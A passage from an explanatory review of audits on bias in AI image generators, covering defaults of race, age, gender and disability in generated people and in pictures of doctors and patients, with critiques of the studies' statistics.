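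Gupta and Brown found more moderate results for occupations than the early audits did. The white share was 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.1% in version 2.1, 60.7% in XL and 62.0% in 3 Medium. These figures are close to the 58% of Americans who identified as white and not Hispanic in the 2020 census. Only 50.5% of the engineers were white, compared with 99% of the software developers in Bianchi and colleagues' audit. The studies used different occupations, prompts and classifiers, so a single figure for "Stable Diffusion" would be misleading. The newer versions were not more diverse, and only 0.7% of the people across all four versions looked Indian.

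### Models released later in 2026

Research on the racial defaults of newer models is incomplete. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Seedream 5 and the older GPT Image 1.5, on scenes such as a fire or a car accident. When the prompt named no group, 68% of the people in danger had medium skin, 27% light skin and 5% dark skin. Among the nearest bystanders, 50% had medium skin, 43% light skin and 6% dark skin.

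The newer models may still draw white people by default, despite these figures. In Balestri's audit, DeepFace labelled almost everyone drawn by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as white, yet the model's average skin tones fell between steps 4 and 6 of the Monk scale. Tang and colleagues counted those steps as medium on a similar ten-step scale. Smoke, water and poor light could also make people in an emergency look darker.

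As of early December 2026, no independent audit appears to have published how often GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draw each race when the prompt names none. Alvero and colleagues included both models but analysed attractiveness. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used an AI model to rate stereotypes from 0 to 5. On prompts that named no group, GPT Image 2 followed the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures but averaged 3.49 for stereotypes, higher than the much older Stable Diffusion 3 (3.22). Gemini 3.1 Flash Image averaged 3.16, but it returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion or professions.

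## How do image models show old people, children and disabled people?

Representation bias and stereotyping need separate tests. Auditors count who appears for prompts like "a person" or "an engineer" to find groups that are missing when the prompt doesn't name them. They compare pictures of "a person with dementia" with pictures of "a person" to find stereotypes of a named group. A model can fail both tests, for example if it never draws a wheelchair user for "a person" but always draws one for "a disabled person".

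### The age of an unspecified person

The neutral prompts in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* produced a narrow range of ages as well as races. In January 2026, the average perceived age of the people pictured was 26.5 years for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5. The prompt "a human being" produced Gemini's youngest average (24.1) and GPT's oldest (33.7), while "someone" produced Gemini's oldest (28.5) and GPT's youngest (29.0).

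Balestri reports that children and old people hardly appeared. The spread of ages is more informative than the average of about 30, which a mixture of toddlers and grandparents could also produce. The published test of the difference between the two models implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. If the ages followed a bell curve, about 95% of the people would be within seven years of their model's average. The real spread may be wider, since DeepFace estimated the ages and could have pulled its estimates for unusual faces towards the middle.

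Pictures on the web had a similar gap before image models were in wide use. *Media Image Landscape* (Thayer and Skufca, 2020), a study for AARP, an American organisation for older people, examined a random sample from 2.7 million online pictures. Nearly half of American adults were 50 or over, but only 15% of the pictures that contained adults included anyone of that age. A group photograph counted if it included one person of that age, so older people may have made up an even smaller share of the adults shown. They rarely appeared at work or with technology. A model trained on such pictures would generate few images of older people even if its output accurately reflected its training data.

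Image models show older women less often than older men. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, prompted DALL·E 3 and Ideogram 1.0 with the names of about 85 occupations in March and April 2024, and checked the 602 usable pictures for signs of age. In Ideogram's pictures, 44.9% of the men and 19.0% of the women had wrinkles or grey hair. In DALL·E 3's, 22.1% of the men and 2.6% of the women (one of 39) did.

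Leppälampi and colleagues report that, across both models, 29.8% of the men and 15.6% of the women showed signs of ageing. This gap of 14 percentage points understates the difference between the sexes, which was 26 points in Ideogram and 20 in DALL·E 3. The combined gap is smaller because Ideogram, which drew more signs of ageing in everyone, produced most of the women, while DALL·E 3 produced most of the men.

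Four of the 192 women had grey hair, compared with 88 of the 410 men. Real women may dye their hair more often than men do, but that wouldn't explain the wrinkles, which Ideogram gave to 42.0% of its men and 18.3% of its women. Differences between occupations could explain some of the gap. Among images of professors in eleven fields, 88% of Ideogram's and 60% of DALL·E 3's had wrinkles, so both models could draw older faces when the role suggested seniority. But 70% of Ideogram's professors and 98% of DALL·E 3's were men. The study doesn't compare men and women within the same occupation, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

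### Older people and people with dementia

When a prompt asks for an old person, auditors look at how the model portrays that person. Allen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AGE BIAS IN ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI)*, used Amazon's image recognition software to compare 456 Midjourney pictures of an "old person" or a "young person" in various situations. The pictures of old people were darker and less sharp than those of young people. Old people smiled in 16% of their pictures, compared with 6% for young people, and wore glasses in 56%, compared with 12%.

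Allen and colleagues conclude that Midjourney associates old people with "antiquity, irrelevance, and dread". Dim lighting is weak evidence for that, especially since the old people smiled more often. Many older people wear glasses, so the difference in glasses may be partly realistic. The lighting is harder to explain by old age itself, but it may come from a convention of portrait photography.

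Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025), in *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, tested whether the portrayal of old people improved over time. They gave DALL·E 2 the same 31 prompts in autumn 2022 and September 2023, and got 164 pictures each time. The prompts used terms from geriatric medicine, such as "frail older adult" and "dementia". Ten raters, eight of them medical students, judged each person's sex, race, social class and emotion. White people appeared about five times as often as people of other races in both years.

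The raters' average count of Asian people rose from 20 to 31, which Martens and colleagues report as a statistically significant increase. Their test compared the raters' tallies, so it shows that the raters saw more Asian people in the second set of pictures, but not that DALL·E 2 had become more likely to draw them. Two random sets of about 150 pictures from an unchanged model would differ by this much about 6% of the time.

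Martens and colleagues found no significant difference between the numbers of positive, neutral and negative expressions in either year. Yet they write in their discussion that the pictures showed negative emotions more often than positive or neutral ones, and treat this as a sign of ageism. Even a clear excess of unhappy faces would have been hard to interpret, because several prompts named illness or frailty and the researchers had no pictures of younger people for comparison.

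Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*, included a comparison group. They asked DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6 for photorealistic portraits of older people, of people with dementia or Alzheimer's disease, and of a "person", "man" or "woman" with no further description. Each model made 528 pictures. The four researchers who classified the faces didn't know which model or prompt had produced them, because a colleague had renamed the files. They counted sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise as negative.

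| Prompt | Negative, DALL·E 3 | Positive, DALL·E 3 | Negative, Midjourney 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further description | 3.1% | 12.4% | 7.5% |
| Older person | 4.7% | 36.9% | 12.8% |
| Dementia or Alzheimer's | 34.2% | 18.7% | 23.2% |

The published group sizes differ slightly from the planned ones, but DALL·E 3's difference between 34.2% and 3.1% is far too large for that to matter. In its pictures, old age alone made people look happier, while a diagnosis made many of them look unhappy. Neutral faces fell from about 85% with no description to 47% with dementia. The cheerful older people may also be a stereotype, and Osinga and colleagues could not tell whether it came from the training data or from OpenAI's attempts to correct a negative stereotype.

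DALL·E 3 drew people sitting in 59 of the dementia pictures, 88 of the pictures of older people without dementia, and only 8 of the pictures with no description. In DALL·E 3, then, sitting was linked more to age than to the diagnosis. Osinga and colleagues warn that such poses can make dementia look like a passive condition.

Dementia can be distressing, and the study has no count of expressions in real photographs of people with dementia, so it can't show that 34.2% is too high. It does show that one word in the prompt changed the facial expression, even though the portrait could have shown any moment of the person's life.

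Charities recommend the phrase "living with dementia" because it puts the person before the disease, and the wording may also affect the picture. In DALL·E 3, "with dementia" seemed to produce more negative faces than "living with dementia", while "living with Alzheimer's disease" produced about as few as prompts that named no disease. But in Midjourney, "living with Alzheimer's disease" was among the phrases that seemed to produce more negative faces. Osinga and colleagues only inspected these differences and didn't test them. Each wording had 48 pictures per model, so a share of about a third has a margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points. The advice from Osinga and colleagues to avoid "with dementia" is easy to follow, but the evidence for it is weak.

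Seifert (2026) argues in *Generative AI in aging societies* that narrow portrayals could also perpetuate themselves. Older people who seldom see themselves shown as competent users of AI may use it less, and developers would then learn less about what older people want. No study of generated pictures has yet tested every step of this hypothesis.

### Children and adultification

Researchers have difficulty studying how models draw children because some products refuse to draw them. Castleman and Korolova had to leave Google's Imagen models out of *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) because the models refused so many requests for pictures of minors. Such filters protect children from abuse, but they also block pictures of children that users request for innocent reasons.

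Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexually aware and more to blame for their behaviour than white girls of the same age. Psychologists first described it in people, and Castleman and Korolova cite research that links it to more frequent school suspensions and juvenile detention. To look for it in image models, they asked four models for pictures of Black and white girls aged 10, 14 and 18 in a dress, adding an adjective about the girl's looks. Each model produced 360 pictures between November 2024 and April 2025. A group of 192 Americans, balanced by race and sex, judged the pictures, with six people judging each one.

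The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked than the white girls. A minus sign means that they looked younger.

| Model | Age 10 | Age 14 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's image model | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Playground v2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | −1.2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.4 | −2.7 | −0.5 |

The largest differences were at 18, when Americans are legally adults. For the two younger ages, only two of the eight differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Meta's model made Black 14-year-olds look older, while Stable Diffusion made Black 10-year-olds look younger. The evidence that image models make Black children look older is therefore weaker than the headline figure of 3.5 years suggests.

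The clothing results were more consistent within two of the models. Playground's pictures showed Black girls in more revealing clothes at every age, by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In Meta's pictures the difference was 0.2 to 0.3 points and was statistically significant only for 10-year-olds. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no reliable difference.

The raters may themselves have tended to see Black girls as older, which would have made every model look more biased than it was. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same group of raters judged Stable Diffusion's Black 10-year-olds to be younger than the white ones. The prompts are a more serious limitation. They all included a word such as "beautiful", so the results may not apply to a plain request for "a girl reading a book". The study also had no pictures of Asian or Latina girls, so it can't show that the effect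 is specific to Black girls.

### Disabled people when the prompt doesn't mention disability

Underrepresentation is hardest to measure for disabled people. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) cites estimates that 16% of the world's population and 28.7% of American adults have a disability. In the United States, cognitive disabilities (13.8% of adults), which usually have no visible sign, are more common than those that affect mobility (12.2%). A fair comparison for generated images would therefore use the smaller share of people whose disability would show in a photograph.

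Visible signs of disability seem to be rarer than they should be. Osinga and colleagues found no assistive devices in their 1,056 portraits, even though about a third showed older people without dementia and about another third showed people with dementia. Most were headshots, which would leave out a cane or a walker but not a hearing aid. Leppälampi and colleagues remark that DALL·E 3 and Ideogram drew mainly able-bodied workers, but they didn't count how many.

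### The wheelchair as a symbol of disability

When a prompt mentions disability, most models draw a wheelchair. For *They Only Care to Show Us the Wheelchair* (2024), Mack and colleagues asked disabled people in focus groups to evaluate generated pictures. According to *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), Mack and colleagues found that the models often drew simplistic types that reinforce misconceptions about disability. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar complaints from disabled participants in earlier research, who said that the people in the pictures looked sad or lonely and that the equipment was sometimes more visible than the person using it.

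Focus groups can explain what is wrong with a picture, but they can't measure how often a model draws pictures like it. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) extended Mack and colleagues' work with a program that lists the objects in each picture. Nearly all of one model's pictures of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. For "a chronic illness", the model often drew people in hospital beds with their faces covered, although many people with chronic illnesses go to work every day.

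Tian and colleagues compared "a person with a disability" with three specific prompts in Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. In July 2025 they generated 100 pictures per prompt with each model, and used CLIP to measure how similar the general pictures were to those of people with a mobility impairment, blind people and deaf people. For each kind of disability c, they calculated

Δ(c) = sim(general, c) − average sim(general, the other two)

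A positive score means that the general pictures look more like those of a given disability than like those of the other two. The published averages for mobility impairment are about 0.086 in Stable Diffusion XL and 0.047 in DALL·E 3, while blindness and deafness scored below zero in both. Both models therefore defaulted to mobility impairment, though DALL·E 3 did so less strongly. Because CLIP also responds to backgrounds and style, these scores rank the three disabilities but don't measure how many pictures contained a wheelchair.

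Lichtenberg and colleagues published a much larger audit in July 2026. They wrote 44 prompts about "a person", such as "a person at a museum", and made seven more versions of each by adding one of these words: "disabled", "impaired", "mobility impaired", "blind", "deaf", "deafblind" or "mute". Seventeen models each generated 20 pictures for every version, 119,680 in total. The models included Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT-Image-1-mini, but none of the newest commercial ones, such as GPT Image 2.

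A program cut out the main person in each picture and sorted the cutouts into ten clusters by similarity. In two clusters, "wheelchair" was one of the most common words in the automatic captions. Based on the published shares, these two clusters contained about 81% of the pictures of "mobility impaired" people and 73% of those of "disabled" people, but only 15% of those of "impaired" people. Words with similar meanings could therefore produce very different pictures. About a third of the pictures of blind people fell in a cluster where "blindfold" was a common caption word, although blind people have no use for blindfolds.

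### Recognisable or varied?

A defender of the models could say that a picture of a disabled person has to show the disability somehow. Many deaf people have no visible sign of deafness, and a user who asked for "a deaf person" and got an ordinary portrait might think the model had ignored the prompt. A wheelchair avoids this problem because viewers readily recognise it as a sign of disability.

Lichtenberg and colleagues found that recognisability came at the cost of variety. They measured variety with the Vendi score:

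VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The variety score is based on how similar the pictures for a prompt are to one another, and is roughly the number of distinct kinds of picture in the set. Twenty identical pictures would score 1, and twenty pictures with nothing in common would score 20. The two wheelchair clusters had the lowest scores, at 1.96, compared with 2.86 for the most varied cluster. They also ranked first and second for how well they matched a text about disability, according to CLIP.

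This suggests how the stereotype could persist. If developers select or tune models by how highly CLIP scores a picture's fit to the prompt, they will reward the wheelchair and penalise a picture of a disabled person without one. But the need for a recognisable sign doesn't justify the lack of variety in everything else. A wheelchair user can be 25, play sport, or look after children, and a picture can show all of that along with the wheelchair.

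### Age, race and sex in pictures of disability

The disabled people in the pictures are usually old. Lichtenberg and colleagues compared each group's share of the pictures with its share when the prompt mentioned no impairment:

R = f(disability) / f(no impairment)

For old white women, the ratio R was 19.6 in pictures of mobility-impaired people and 11.4 in pictures of "disabled" people. For young white women, it was 0.22 and 0.31, respectively. Old white men had the highest R in pictures of blind people, at 7.2.

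Such large ratios reflect both representation bias and stereotyping. They are high partly because models draw so few old women. If old white women made up 0.5% of the people drawn without an impairment, a ratio of 19.6 would bring them to about 10% of the mobility-impaired people, and if they made up 2%, it would bring them to 39%. Some of the excess is realistic, since disability becomes more common with age, but the audit doesn't show how much because it doesn't compare the images with the real ages of disabled people.

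Skin tone can also become more uniform. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025), Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan studied pictures of people with stigmatised identities, a broader category than disability. They measured how far the skin colour in each picture was from the average for its prompt. Viewers may not notice differences below 5 units. In Stable Diffusion XL, 66.9% of the results for stigmatised identities fell below that threshold, compared with about 30% in versions 1.5 and 2.1.

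Much of that change may have nothing to do with stigma, because Stable Diffusion XL's images could have become more uniform for everyone. In a more direct comparison, 64.8% of the model's results for stigmatised identities varied less than those for people with no stated stigma. The figure should be near 50% if stigma made no difference, so the effect seems real but moderate.

### Competence, mood and mental illness

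Psychologists often describe stereotypes by how warm and competent a group seems, and people tend to rate disabled people as warm but not very competent. Lichtenberg and colleagues tested for this by using CLIP to compare generated pictures with phrases such as "friendly" and "confident". People drawn as "disabled" or "mobility impaired" scored lower on both qualities than people with no stated impairment, though their competence scores rose when the prompt gave them something to do. The researchers didn't ask any disabled people to judge the pictures, and CLIP may have its own associations with wheelchairs, so a viewer might not see these people as cold or incapable.

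Tian and colleagues' research on mental illness shows that automatic judgments of pictures can be misleading. They used each model to generate 300 pictures of people with bipolar disorder, depression or an anxiety disorder, then had a program answer questions about the pictures. The program rated the overall mood as negative in 99.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88.0% of DALL·E 3's. Yet it described at least 93% of the people's expressions, and at least 70% of the backgrounds, in neutral terms. It is hard to see what created the negative mood if the faces and settings didn't, so the answers probably depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

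Human judges also reversed the ranking of the two models. Three people compared pairs of pictures, one from each model, and chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgments, though they agreed only modestly (kappa = 0.27). Tian and colleagues suggest that DALL·E 3's more detailed scenes conveyed more emotion.

Both methods showed that the models drew mental illness more negatively than physical disability. For Stable Diffusion XL, the judges chose the picture of mental illness as the more negative in 46 of 48 comparisons. Some of this difference follows from the prompts, since depression involves low mood. But people with these conditions also have ordinary days, and a model that always draws the worst moment makes an often invisible illness look obvious.

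The largest audit left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they have few visible signs, and Tian and colleagues' similarity test left out chronic illness and some mental health conditions for the same reason. Researchers therefore know most about how models show the disabilities that are easiest for them to draw. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Bennett, Kane and Harrington, who worked with disabled people and found that models failed to generate images of certain conditions.

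### Disabled people as users

Disabled people also encounter the racial and gender defaults when they use these tools to make pictures of other things. Johnson and colleagues held seven focus groups with 20 disabled Americans about their everyday use of generative AI. A group this small can identify problems but not show how common they are. One participant, who made pictures for social media, said that she usually got a white man if she didn't specify gender and ethnicity, and that asking again would "just repeat the same white male".

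Another participant, who has chronic pain, asked ChatGPT for a Christmas picture of Black women with ornaments and got several versions of the same woman. She got some variety only by describing each person in great detail. Johnson and colleagues count this extra work as part of an "accessibility tax", the additional time, money and effort that disabled people spend to get the same benefit from a technology as others do. Repeatedly rewriting a prompt is harder for someone who finds typing painful.

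## Who is drawn as the doctor?

Auditors can compare generated doctors with real ones, whereas there is no exact standard for what "a person" should look like. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) publishes the race and sex of physicians in the United States, and many audits use its figures for comparison. Most have found too many white people, too many men, or both. The size of the excess depends on the model, the prompt and the group of real doctors in the comparison, and a few results show white people or men underrepresented instead.

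### Surgeons and physicians

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Overcoming AI's diversity problem when creating images* mentions an audit of AI-generated pictures of surgeons, published in *JAMA Surgery*. In May 2023, the researchers gave three models the prompt "a photo of the face of a" followed by one of eight surgical specialties, and generated 2,400 pictures. Seven reviewers judged the race and sex of the people shown.

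| | Women | Not white |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Practising American surgeons | 14.7% | 22.8% |
| American surgical trainees | 35.8% | 37.4% |

Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew surgeons almost exclusively as white men, while DALL·E 2's pictures came very close to the real demographics of practising surgeons. This match may be due more to OpenAI's efforts to vary DALL·E 2's pictures than to what the model learned about surgeons. The audit concludes that the other two models amplified societal biases, but it compared their pictures with the workforce rather than with their training data.

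Another 1,200 pictures came from prompts that named the United States, Nigeria or China. Naming a country increased the share of surgeons who weren't white, but the share of women did not change for Nigeria or China.

*Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (Lee, Morcos and colleagues, 2024) found a milder racial skew among doctors in general. In February and March 2024, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures on five platforms with prompts such as "photo of a doctor in the United States". White people made up 82% of the generated doctors, compared with 63% of American physicians, and men made up 93%, compared with 62%. One platform, Imagine, drew no women in 200 pictures.

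The extra white doctors mostly replaced Asian doctors (4% of the pictures, 21% of American physicians) and Latino doctors (1% and 7%). Black people were also overrepresented, making up 12% of the generated doctors but 6% of physicians.

Counting doctors only as white or non-white would hide how far Jasper Art's images were from the real workforce. Jasper's doctors were 54% white, which is below the real share, and Midjourney's were 79% white. But when all racial groups are counted, both were about equally far from the workforce, with a total variation distance of 0.23 for Jasper and 0.22 for Midjourney. Jasper drew nearly five times the real share of Black doctors and no Latino doctors.

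### How the job title changes the result

DALL·E 2's doctors were 90% white in Lee and colleagues' audit, but its surgeons were only 77% white in the earlier one. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, used the same model to generate 100 pictures for each of 19 specialties and found an even wider range, from 21.6% white for psychiatrists to 77.2% for anaesthesiologists. The psychiatrist figure is uncertain because four medical residents all had to agree on each person's race, and 46.4% of the psychiatrists were labelled "other or unknown". Sutera and colleagues considered the racial labels too uncertain for statistical tests.

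Job titles also affect who is drawn within a single specialty. *Beyond the stereotypes* (Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues, 2024) describes a test from January 2024 that generated 100 pictures for each of six anaesthesia titles. The pictures came from Midjourney 5.1 and a model the paper calls "ChatGPT DALL-E2". The version of DALL·E is uncertain, because OpenAI connected DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023. The table gives the share of people whom three reviewers judged to be white.

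| Job title | ChatGPT | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| General anaesthesiologist | 71.8% | 82.6% |
| Cardiac anaesthesiologist | 49.8% | 78.7% |
| Paediatric anaesthesiologist | 54.4% | 87.5% |
| Obstetric anaesthesiologist | 43.8% | 91.6% |
| Regional anaesthesiologist | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Head of department | 96.0% | 87.9% |

White doctors made up about 64% of ChatGPT's pictures on average, close to the 61.1% of American Society of Anesthesiologists members who identify as white. But a sixth of the pictures showed heads of department, far more than their share of any real workforce. Without those pictures, the average falls to 57%.

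Many of the pictures of "a pediatric anesthesiologist" showed children, and the reviewers gave Midjourney's pictures a median score of 6 out of 7 for "baby-faced". Midjourney's figure of 87.5% white for that title therefore includes white children as well as doctors.

The reviewers' agreement on race, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.87 for Midjourney's obstetric anaesthesiologists to 0.13 for ChatGPT's heads of department, which is barely better than chance. The 96% figure could still be right despite the low kappa. If each reviewer called about 96% of the heads of department white, a kappa of 0.13 means that two reviewers gave the same label to about 93% of the pictures.

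A newer model also responded to small changes in wording. For *What Does a Doctor Look Like?*, Heer-Stavert asked ChatGPT for eight headshots each of "NHS", "UK" and "US" doctors. The prompt naming the NHS, Britain's public health service, produced mostly doctors from ethnic minorities. Medical Independent's *AI images distort medical reality* (2026) identifies the version as GPT-5.1 Thinking and reports that six of the eight US doctors were white. Eight American physicians picked at random would include at least six white people about 38% of the time, so that result is not evidence of bias. In BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* (2025), Heer-Stavert concludes that pictures of doctors "can vary considerably with minor changes to prompts".

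### Students, specialists and heads of department

If models associate status with white men, the share of white men should rise with seniority. The evidence for this is better for sex than for race.

In *Portrayal of Medical Students in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images*, Bui, Yi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's DALL-E to generate 300 pictures from the prompt "medical student". Women made up 76% of the students and white people 74%, both higher shares than in American medical schools. Black and Latino students more often wore scrubs, the loose uniforms of hospital staff, while white students more often wore white coats or collared shirts. Real students wear all of these, but the prompt gave no reason for clothing to vary with race.

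An Australian audit of DALL·E 3 reached the opposite result on sex. *Studies Reveal Gender and Ethnicity Biases in AI-Generated Images*, by Cuevas Crespo, reports that researchers at Charles Sturt University found that the model's pictures of medical students put women at a disadvantage. That audit included group pictures, and the two audits may have used different versions of the model.

*Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions of anesthesia* (Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of seniority most directly. In July and August 2025, the team used DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6, Leonardo AI and Gemini to generate 4,400 pictures of ten roles in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, from trainees to heads of department. Overall, 68% of the people looked white and 68.5% were men. Skin tone was light for about 71%, medium for 26.5% and dark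 for 2.9%. In several models, more than 80% of the people in leadership roles looked white.

In the study by Beldagli and colleagues, men made up about 75% of the heads of department and 65% of the people in other roles, averaged over the four models. They write that leadership positions "consistently displayed the highest male proportions", but their figures include exceptions. Gemini drew 43% of heads as women, compared with 24% of people in other roles. The role with the highest share of men was "intensive care fellow", at about 80%. A fellow is a doctor in advanced training, and the models may have responded to the everyday sense of the word, "man", although Midjourney drew 82% of its pain fellows as women.

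Real heads of department may well be whiter and more often male than their staff. Neither anaesthesia audit compared its generated department heads with real ones, so the pictures could exaggerate an actual difference or reproduce it. Seniority had little effect on race in the pictures of ophthalmologists. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that 25% of DALL·E 2's ophthalmologists were not white, compared with 27.5% of the "young, inexperienced" ones.

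Prestige can also affect whether a model draws a nurse as a woman or a man. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that six downloadable models always drew nurses as women, while up to 97% of surgeons and cardiologists were men. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reported a small test of Midjourney 5 and ChatGPT in April 2024, which also produced only women for "nurse", but a man when the prompt asked for a critical care nurse.

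Age is the trait that most clearly follows seniority. In Gisselbaek and colleagues' audit, 99% of ChatGPT's general anaesthesiologists looked younger than 40, while 57% of its heads of department looked older than 60. Overall, 62% of the people ChatGPT drew and 33% of those Midjourney drew looked under 40, compared with 22% of the American society's members. The paper's abstract contradicts these data by stating that younger anaesthesiologists were underrepresented. In the 2025 pictures, fewer than 3% of the people looked over 60, mostly in leadership roles, whereas 23% of the society's members are 60 or older. Few of these audits recorded whether any doctor had a visible disability.

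### When DALL·E 3 drew few white doctors

In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) found very different results for intensive care. In July and August 2024, they prompted three models to "generate an image of a physician specialising in critical care medicine" for adults or for children, 300 times each. DALL·E 3's doctors for adults were 78.3% women and 90.0% non-white, compared with 27.3% and 45.6% of practising American specialists. Midjourney 6.0 and Stable Diffusion 3.0 drew far fewer women than DALL·E 3, but their non-white shares, 43.3% and 40.7%, did not differ significantly from the real share.

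In Beldagli and colleagues' audit a year later, only 24% of the intensive care specialists drawn by DALL·E 3 were women, and its pictures were among the most uniformly white of the four models. Chance can't explain such a difference between samples of 300 and 100 pictures. Choi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had adjusted the model for fairness, though the details aren't public. If it did so by rewriting prompts, a likely method, the two audits may have measured different rewriting instructions rather than different defaults. Saved copies of the rewritten prompts would help show whether they did.

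Confusion over model versions makes the literature look more contradictory than it is. Choi and colleagues contrast their findings with the surgeon audit as if both had tested DALL·E 3, but the audit's images of surgeons came from DALL·E 2.

### A doctor and a patient in one scene

Pictures of a doctor with a patient show whom a model draws in each role. OwnYourAI's *From Paternalism to Pixels*, an AI company's summary of research on such pictures, describes 200 scenes, half from DALL·E 3 (2024) and half from GPT Image 1 (2025). Each model made 50 scenes set in the 1960s, when doctors were expected to decide for their patients, and 50 set after 2000, when patients were expected to take part in decisions.

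| Scenes | White doctors | Male doctors | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, 1960s | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| DALL·E 3, after 2000 | 88% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT Image 1, 1960s | at least 98% | at least 98% | 44% |
| GPT Image 1, after 2000 | 96% | 94% | 72% |

GPT Image 1 drew no Black doctors in the modern scenes, and the only doctors who weren't white were Asian. Its patients were more often Black in the modern scenes than in the 1960s scenes, so a historical setting can't explain the pattern.

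OwnYourAI describes the typical scene as a white male doctor with a Black female patient. The figures support this description better on race than on gender. In DALL·E 3's modern scenes, most of the doctors were women and 31 of the 50 patients were men. For GPT Image 1, the summary reports that 73% of male patients, 60% of female patients and 72% of all patients were Black, which implies that only about five of the 50 patients were women.

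A simple white default doesn't easily explain these results, because it would have made most of the patients white too. The results fit better with the theory that models associate whiteness with professional authority, as does Midjourney's difficulty depicting Black doctors treating white children. No country's demographics would explain the contrast either. A country where 72% of patients are Black would probably have many Black doctors, and in the United States far fewer than 72% of patients are Black. The sample is small, but the difference between the roles is much too large to be due to chance.

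### Which doctors are the right comparison?

In May 2023, DALL·E 2's pictures of surgeons matched practising American surgeons almost exactly by race and gender. Compared with surgical trainees, the share of non-white people in the pictures was about 15 percentage points too low, and the share of women 20 points too low. Choi and colleagues found a similar racial gap in adult intensive care. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion matched the specialists by race, but their shares of non-white people were 12 and 15 points below the trainees' 55.7%.

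Compared with the current workforce, DALL·E 2 drew significantly too few women in six of the 19 specialties in Sutera and colleagues' audit and too many in seven. Compared with current residents, it drew too few in 12. Hartley and Fisher (2025) found a similar result in *Seeing Is Believing?*, which compared generated pictures with British trainees. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they generated 1,200 pictures of doctors in 30 specialties, using DeepAI and Microsoft Designer, which ran DALL·E 3. Men made up 82% of the doctors in the pictures but 47% of recent recruits to specialist training.

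Unlike some other comparisons with trainees, an audit by Lin and colleagues, cited by Sutera and colleagues, found no significant difference in ethnic make-up between generated faces and American medical residents. But it used only 12 pictures per specialty, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way.

The workforce is the natural reference for a picture of surgeons as they are now. It also reflects past admissions, since a surgeon who qualified 35 years ago counts as much as one who qualified last year. Trainees are a better guide to the profession today's students will join, which matters for a recruitment leaflet. But they are a demanding standard for pictures generated from the word "surgeon", because many won't be fully qualified for years. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* argues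 that no single target fits every use, and recommends choosing the reference by the purpose of the picture.

If a prompt names no country, the world's doctors are arguably a fairer reference than America's. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence When Representing Cardiologists* puts women at about half of medical students and graduates worldwide. By that standard, most sets of generated doctors would include too many men. Figures on race can be missing even at the regional level. The European anaesthesiology society told Gisselbaek and colleagues that it doesn't collect them.

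The world's population is a rough substitute for the world's doctors, and using it reverses the conclusion about DALL·E 3. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 11% of people are white, so DALL·E 3, which drew 90% of its doctors as non-white, was close to the global share, while the models that matched American specialists drew far too many white people. The true share of doctors who are white is probably somewhat higher, because richer countries have more doctors per person. But Midjourney's surgeons of May 2023, all of them men and 99.5% of them white, don't match any of these references.

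## Who is drawn as the patient?

The race of a generated patient depends partly on who else is in the picture. When DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1 drew a doctor with a patient, most of the patients were Black. But when the prompt asks only for a patient with a certain disease, most of the generators tested draw a white person. Researchers can test pictures of patients more strictly than pictures of doctors, because epidemiologists publish the usual age, sex and origin of patients for many diseases.

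### Portraits of 29 diseases

*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit of generated patients, analysed 9,060 pictures made in February and October 2024. Each prompt was "Photo of the face of a patient with" followed by one of 29 diseases. The researchers aimed for 80 pictures of each disease from each of four generators: Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney. Adobe blocked pictures of patients with HIV or liver cirrhosis, and Bing stopped after 20 pictures of people with substance use disorder.

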